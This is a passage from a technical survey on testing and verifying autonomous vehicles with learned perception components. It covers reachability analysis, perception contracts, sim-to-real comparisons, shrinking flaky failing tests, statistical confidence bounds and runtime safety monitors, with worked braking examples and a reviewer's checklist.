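Another option is to ignore probabilities and assume only that the estimated state is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute every starting state from which some sequence of such errors leads to a failure. They work backwards from the failure states and define

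V(x) = the smallest safety margin during a run from x, under the worst possible errors.

If V(x) is positive, no sequence of errors within the bounds can cause a failure from x. This holds even if the errors persist, change suddenly or depend on what the vehicle does, so the method doesn't require a model of how they cluster.

One of their tests also involves an aircraft on a taxiway. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 s. They measured a neural network's errors on simulated runway images and widened the error bounds until they could no longer prove safety. The proof held for bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the measured errors. When the bounds contained 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but controllers with different settings remained safe.

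The remaining 0.32% matters because a run uses 200 images, at ten a second. If each image had an independent 0.32% chance of an error outside the bounds, about 47% of runs would contain at least one such error. Most of those runs might still end safely, but the proof would not cover them.

In another test, a lunar rover drives in the dark while its position estimate gets steadily worse. Lin and colleagues compared their calculation with random sampling of 10,000 error sequences from each starting state. The sampling missed many unsafe starting states, probably because random errors rarely keep pushing the rover in the same harmful direction. Importance sampling could find more harmful error sequences but would not prove that none remained.

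A worst-case method can also classify too many states as unsafe. For a similar rover, the established tool NNV 2.0 marked a region 1.9 times as large as Lin and colleagues' method did for predictions 0.5 s ahead, and 3.2 times as large for predictions 2.5 s ahead. NNV approximates the set of possible states at each step, and the approximation errors add up.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same build-up when bounds on perception errors are too loose, and proposes bounds that vary with the state. In the braking example, suppose tests show that the delay can reach 1 s for distant obstacles but never exceeds 0.4 s for those within 45 m. The region of uncertainty then shrinks from 30–45 m to 30–33 m.

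The calculation uses a grid, which limits it to systems with few variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables require a million grid points and six require a trillion. A missed obstacle is also hard to describe as a bounded error in the vehicle's own position.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states which outputs are acceptable in each true state of the system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives two conditions for such a contract that together ensure the system is safe. Conformance means that the real component's output is always acceptable under the contract. Correctness means that the controller keeps the system safe whichever acceptable output it receives.

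A suitable contract for the braking example requires the detector to report an obstacle at distance g within (g − 25)/20 seconds. Correctness follows from the physics of braking. Conformance depends on the detector, which, with exponential delays, violates the contract in 2.3% of runs, exactly those that crash.

Miao and colleagues use a contract in reverse while the car is driving. From each perception output, a neural network estimates a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. They tested this in the CARLA simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front.

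All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%) and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8%. In the 12 runs that still failed, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point. On data not used for training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

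The proof that the correction works is therefore sound, but one of its premises fails in almost a tenth of cases. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) similarly criticises earlier work for checking its approximation of perception only on data, with no formal bound on how often real errors would fall outside that approximation.

### Performance across operating conditions

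Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, start from the component instead of the system. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and estimate how well the component performs in each. The overall performance is the average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(detection) = Σ P(situation) × P(detection | situation).

They assume the detection rate is constant within a situation and estimate it as (detections + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of people the detector should have found. This keeps estimates from small samples away from 0% and 100%. The table shows results for a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving images.

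| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The weighted average is also 65.3%, but Herd and colleagues' measure of its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled estimate. This measure accounts for the lack of data in rare situations and for doubt about how often each situation occurs.

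The results are easy to reuse for a different mix of driving conditions, without any new tests. If a fleet moved to a place where 10% of its driving was in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, its expected detection rate would be 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 25% = 61%. The estimate for fog would still be based on only 22 people.

Defining situations in more detail soon leaves too little data for each one. Ten properties with three values each produce 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the images. The detection rate also counts harmless and dangerous misses equally, but a region of uncertainty could show which misses are dangerous. Herd and colleagues leave combining the results of several components for future work.

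### When separation works better

Analysing the system and the component separately is better when the tester needs a guarantee and can defend the assumptions behind it. A joint search such as MLCSHE can find dangerous pairs of scenario and behaviour, but it can't show that none remain. Reachability analysis can show this for every error within its bounds.

Another advantage is that component test results can be reused when other parts of the system change. If better brakes shorten the stopping distance in the braking example from 25 to 20 m, the permitted delay becomes (g − 20)/20 seconds. The tester can compare the existing delay measurements with the new limit without running the detector again, as long as the change doesn't affect what the detector sees.

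Knowledge about individual components can also reduce the testing needed. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz et al., 2025) describes an emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance estimates. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the learned camera system outputs. Perception therefore needs testing only when at least one of the conditions fails.

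Suppose the guarantees cover 80% of driving and perception is the only possible cause of a crash. If 3,000 random tests of the whole system produce no crash, the crash probability is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the tester instead runs all 3,000 tests on the uncovered 20% and again sees no crash, the bound for all driving is 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.02%. In their case studies of braking and a drone, Vin and colleagues also obtained stronger guarantees than whole-system testing did with the same amount of computation.

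### When separation fails

Loose bounds are the most common problem. If the worst-case component causes a crash in every scenario, or the guaranteed success rate is 3.6%, the tester learns little and still has to test everything.

Separate component tests can also be misleading when the system's actions affect the component's errors. When a car brakes hard, its camera tilts towards the road, and when it drifts sideways, the camera records the lane markings from an unusual angle. Images recorded during smooth driving contain few such views.

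The results of Miao and colleagues point to this problem. Of the 12 runs that failed despite their correction, nine used one steering controller, three used another and none used the third, although all three were tested on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same perception networks. Some controllers may have steered the car into positions where perception was worse, or they may have been less tolerant of the same perception errors.

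The analysis is harder when several components interact. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and either one is enough to trigger the brakes. If the tester makes the camera always wrong and keeps the radar perfect, every run is safe. Every run is also safe if the radar is always wrong and the camera is perfect, so both regions of uncertainty are empty. The car still crashes when both sensors miss the same obstacle. Making both sensors always wrong would reveal the crash, but might put every scenario in the region of uncertainty. To estimate the risk, the tester needs to know how often the two fail together.

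A system of correct components can also fail because of how they exchange information. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are not enough if the connections between components do not preserve the meaning of the information they carry. In the Tempe crash, a contract that required only an accurate position in each frame would not have prevented the tracking software from discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her classification changed.

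Some methods combine separate analysis with joint sampling. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and perception with a learned model that takes random inputs. The method divides the starting states into cells and samples starting states and random inputs together to look for failures. It also computes bounds on the model's possible outputs, which can prove a cell safe. Such a proof applies to the real system only if the learned model can reproduce every error the real perception makes.

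## Confirming violations and stating what the tests show

Searching and sampling both produce pairs in which the simulated car broke a safety requirement. Some of these violations result from simulator faults, and others need detector errors that never happen in practice. The recorded type of failure can also be wrong. *Bug2Scenario* describes a manual check of 169 failures that an automated tool had recorded in the Autoware driving system. The reviewers disagreed with the recorded type in 13 cases and were unsure about 19 more.

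### Rerunning the pair

The tester first reruns the scenario with the recorded component outputs, then with the real component responding live. In the braking example, replaying the pair (40 m, 0.8 s) always ends in a crash because the car needs 41 m to stop. With the real detector, only 2.4% of runs at 40 m end in a crash. A test report needs both results because the first confirms that this delay causes a crash and the second measures how often the scenario leads to one.

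The run that revealed the violation should not count towards the failure rate, since the tester chose the pair because it failed. If 9 of 30 fresh reruns fail, the estimated failure rate is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 17% to 48%.

### Shrinking a test that fails only sometimes

A failing run may last for minutes and involve dozens of road users, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging, a method by Zeller and Hildebrandt, removes parts of a failing test and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. When a test fails only half the time, however, one safe run after removing a part doesn't show that the part mattered.

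*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* therefore replaces the single run with a statistical comparison:

1. The program runs the original test repeatedly, groups similar failures and selects the most common group.
2. It cuts everything after the failure and starts the test from the halfway point of what remains.
3. It runs the shorter test 30 times. It accepts the cut if the selected failure is still about as frequent and its measured characteristics, such as where a robot left the track, show no significant difference.
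4. After an accepted cut it halves the test again. Otherwise it restores part of what it removed.

"About as frequent" means the odds of the failure in the original are at most 1.68 times the odds in the shorter test. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, the shorter test must fail in at least 12. A shorter test whose true failure rate is 50% would still fall below this threshold about 10% of the time. The comparison of characteristics, by contrast, may accept a test that fails for another reason, because it can rarely detect a difference with only a few failures.

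Thirty runs per cut take a long time. A faster variant checks most cuts with a single run, postpones the full comparison, and goes back to an earlier version of the test if the comparison fails. A third variant also looks for natural starting points, such as moments when all the lifts in a building stand still.

The experiments covered three systems. The first assigns lifts to up to 6,558 passengers in a one-day test. The second is a small rover that a neural network steers around a track. The third is a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The table gives the range of averages across test cases for the third version with 30 runs per comparison.

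| System | Main source of randomness | Time before failure removed | Runs of the shortened test that reproduced the failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts, six cases | The dispatching algorithm | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover, three tracks | Simulator, image processing and communication delays | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| Robot arm, three long tasks | The model's choice of movements | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

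The shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left less time for unrelated random events. Using too few repeats during shortening could make them less reliable. On one rover track, tests shortened with ten runs per comparison reproduced the failure only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for tests shortened with 30. Forty runs took the longest in every case and brought no consistent improvement.

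The failure rate of a shortened test can be much higher than the risk on the road. At 40 m, the car in the braking example crashes if the delay exceeds 0.75 s. If a shortened test starts when the detector has already missed the obstacle for 0.7 s, the crash probability is e^(−0.05/0.2) ≈ 78%, compared with 2.4% in the original test. The higher rate makes the shortened test much better for debugging, but the tester still has to use the 2.4% when estimating risk.

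For a scenario-behaviour pair, the tester can shrink the behaviour as well as the scenario, by replacing wrong detector outputs with correct ones and checking whether the car still crashes. Removing wrong outputs that the crash doesn't depend on also makes the pair more plausible, because each one makes the sequence of outputs less probable.

After any change to a test, the tester should check that the failure still has the same cause. In the *Bug2Scenario* experiment, 94 of 180 new variants of known failures triggered a failure, but reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65.

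### Checking whether the real component behaves that way

Sharifi and colleagues consider unrealistic detector errors harmless for a monitor, but a developer needs to know which violations are worth fixing. To find out, the developer can run a realisability test, which checks whether the behaviour that led to a violation appears in the real component's output.

The tester should first describe the behaviour by the part that causes the violation, such as failing to report an obstacle at 40 m for more than 0.75 s. A real detector may well do this, but it will practically never repeat an exact sequence of 100 bounding boxes. The tester then renders the scenario many times with different lighting, textures and sensor noise, runs the real detector on the images and counts the delays above 0.75 s. With the detector in the braking example, about seven of 300 such runs would have a delay that long.

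If none of the 300 runs contains such a delay, the behaviour could still occur, but the tester can be 95% confident that its probability under those rendering conditions is below about 1%. The tester can also look for similar delays in recordings from real roads, or search for lighting and textures that cause one. A case found by such a search shows that the behaviour is possible on simulated images, but doesn't show that it is common. Pairs that nobody has reproduced are still worth keeping because a retrained detector may produce them.

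Piazzoni and colleagues compare three ways to include perception in a test: an error model, simulated sensor data and a physical vehicle. A tester can check a violation with each in that order, so that only the most promising cases reach the expensive tests on a physical vehicle.

### Finding the part at fault

To find out which part caused a violation, the tester can replace one part at a time and repeat the run. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes such an experiment with a small-scale car that had to drive around obstacles. One of the two driving systems used a single neural network and a camera, while the other was modular and detected obstacles with lidar and a conventional clustering algorithm. Some of the tests were mixed, meaning that a real car drove with simulated objects added to its sensor data.

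| Driving system and course | Failures with the real car | Failures in simulation | Failures in the mixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation produced failures that the real car did not have in the first row and missed real failures in the other two. To explain the second row, the experimenters gave the modular system's planner the true obstacle positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, which suggests that perception caused the failures. The simulation had missed the problem because its sensor data was too clean. The sample is small, though. If perception made no difference, all four failures would still occur in the runs with real perception about 4% of the time by chance.

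A replacement that prevents the crash doesn't show who should fix it. In the pair (40 m, 0.8 s), either a faster detector or stronger brakes would avoid the collision, so developers need an agreed limit on the detector's response time to assign responsibility. If the detector must report obstacles within 0.5 s, it is at fault. If it may take 1 s, the car was driving too fast for its detector.

Comparing a simulator with measurements can reveal faults in the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a simulated car whose body barely rolled under sharp sideways acceleration, an error the researchers noticed only when they compared the simulation with a real vehicle. A real car's body rolls more as sideways acceleration increases, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff.

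A second simulator can expose some faults before vehicle testing. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast simulator where a classifier predicts that it will agree with a detailed one, and the detailed one everywhere else. The classifier is trained on paired runs of the two simulators. This method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as using that simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Rerunning only the fast simulator's failures in the detailed one would have removed false alarms, but not found the failures that the fast simulator missed.

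### From simulation to the track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of a Californian test site and simulated Apollo turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

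They then repeated seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations, five were unsafe (62.5%), including one collision. Of the 15 based on safe simulations, 14 stayed safe (93.3%). The 95% Wilson intervals are wide (31% to 86% and 70% to 99%) and treat the runs as independent, although the eight runs based on unsafe simulations came from only two tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

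The 62.5% failure rate on the track could occur even with a perfect simulator. If a test fails in 60% of simulated reruns, about five failures in eight track runs would be expected. It would be better to repeat each test both in simulation and on the track and compare the failure rates.

Fremont and colleagues used recordings from the track to identify likely causes of the six unsafe runs: planning in four, prediction in one and perception in one. The perception failure, in which Apollo missed the pedestrian for at least a second, led to the collision.

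A newer comparison gave much weaker support for trusting simulated passes. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested 60 sets of small changes to a rover's camera images, each twice in simulation and on the physical rover.

| Simulated result | Failed on the physical rover | Stayed safe on the physical rover |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 58 | 3 |
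| Stayed safe | 28 | 31 |

About 95% of the tests that failed in simulation also failed on the physical rover, but 47% of the tests that passed in simulation (28 of 59) failed on the rover. The physical track had tighter turns, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers had also generated the image changes to cause failures, so the 47% rate does not apply to ordinary driving.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Realistic images alone are therefore weak evidence that a system that passes a test in simulation would also pass it on the road.

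### What a campaign without violations supports

Suppose a tester draws 300 independent runs and none ends in a violation. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%.

The limit applies only to the distribution of scenarios and behaviours from which the tester drew the runs. If that distribution contains only dry roads, the limit does not cover rain. The tester also cannot apply the formula to runs chosen by a guided search, because those runs are not independent draws from traffic.

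Repeats of the same scenario do not count as new scenarios. If the tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the scenario alone decides the outcome, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. If no run shows a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. After the developer fixes a violation, the tester needs to sample new scenarios, because the car may now be overfitted to the old ones.

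### When the error model is wrong or the component changes

In the braking example, the crash probability is 0.33% if the average detection delay is 0.1 s and 2.3% if it is 0.2 s. Suppose the error model uses 0.1 s but the real average is 0.2 s. The tester then has a 37% chance of seeing no crash in 300 simulated runs and concluding that the rate is below 1%, which is less than half the true rate. More runs with the same model would not correct the error. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* likewise gives visibly higher accident probabilities when perception fails with probability 10⁻³ than with probability 10⁻⁴.

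A tester can allow for an imperfect model by adding a margin. Let δ be the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to the same set of runs. Then

real violation probability ≤ violation probability under the model + δ.

Small errors add up over a run. If the model's distribution for each output can be off by 0.1 percentage points, δ can reach 10 percentage points over 100 outputs, and the limit rises from 1% to 11%. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ this way, δ would have to be smaller than 10⁻⁷, and checking that would take tens of millions of recorded runs.

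Retraining the component changes the distribution of behaviour, so the old limit no longer applies. Reweighting the old runs doesn't help if they contain no violations, because the weighted sum is still zero. Even without retraining, the component in the car may differ from the one tested. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, describes developers compressing networks for use in vehicles and then repeating the simulation tests.

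Repeated releases also increase the chance that a dangerous version passes. If twelve versions each had a violation rate just above 1%, there would be a 45% chance that at least one would complete 300 runs without a violation. Testing each version with about 550 runs would reduce that chance to 5%.

### Using the results while the car drives

A runtime monitor based on the hazard boundary must warn early enough for the fallback to work. The car in the braking example needs 2.5 s to stop from 20 m/s.

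Sharifi therefore developed a second kind of monitor, which forecasts a safety measure such as the distance from the centre of the lane. Its inputs are the learned component's recent outputs and the conditions around the vehicle (Sharifi and Stocco, 2024, *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*). It needs no access to the component's internals, which is useful when another company supplied the component.

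The monitor forecasts a range of values instead of a single one. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 m of a taxiway's centreline, and the forecast for 3 s ahead has a median of 6 m and a 90th percentile of 8.5 m. A monitor that uses the 90th percentile raises an alarm, but one that uses the median does not. Using the 90th percentile misses fewer violations but causes more false alarms.

Sharifi tested four types of forecasting network on a taxiing aircraft and a car, both simulated, with some forecasts reaching 3 s ahead. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for forecasting time series, predicted imminent violations best while keeping computing costs acceptable. One of the measures was the F₃ score, which gives more weight to catching violations than to avoiding false alarms:

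F₃ = 10PR/(9P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of violations that the monitor catches. A monitor with P = 50% and R = 95% scores 0.87, while one with these values reversed scores only 0.52.

When violations are rare, most of even a good monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose one in 10,000 three-second periods is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of safe periods. It will raise about 12 false alarms per hour, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct. If each alarm makes the car pull over, these stops create new risks, so the tester should repeat the system tests with the monitor switched on.

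### A reviewer's checklist

- Identify the exact versions of the component, the rest of the driving system and the simulator, and check that the same versions are in the car.
- Find the distributions of scenarios and component behaviour, and the evidence that they match real driving.
- Separate random draws from guided searches, and count distinct scenarios separately from repeats.
- For each violation, look for the number of fresh reruns and failures, both with recorded outputs and with the real component.
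- Check that the shortened test still fails for the original reason.
- Ask whether the real component has produced the behaviour, and in how many attempts.
- Look for evidence that separates component, controller and simulator faults, including track results for both simulated failures and simulated passes.
- For a campaign without violations, recalculate the upper limit and add a margin for errors in the model.
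- If the car relies on a monitor, check its missed violations, false alarms and warning time.
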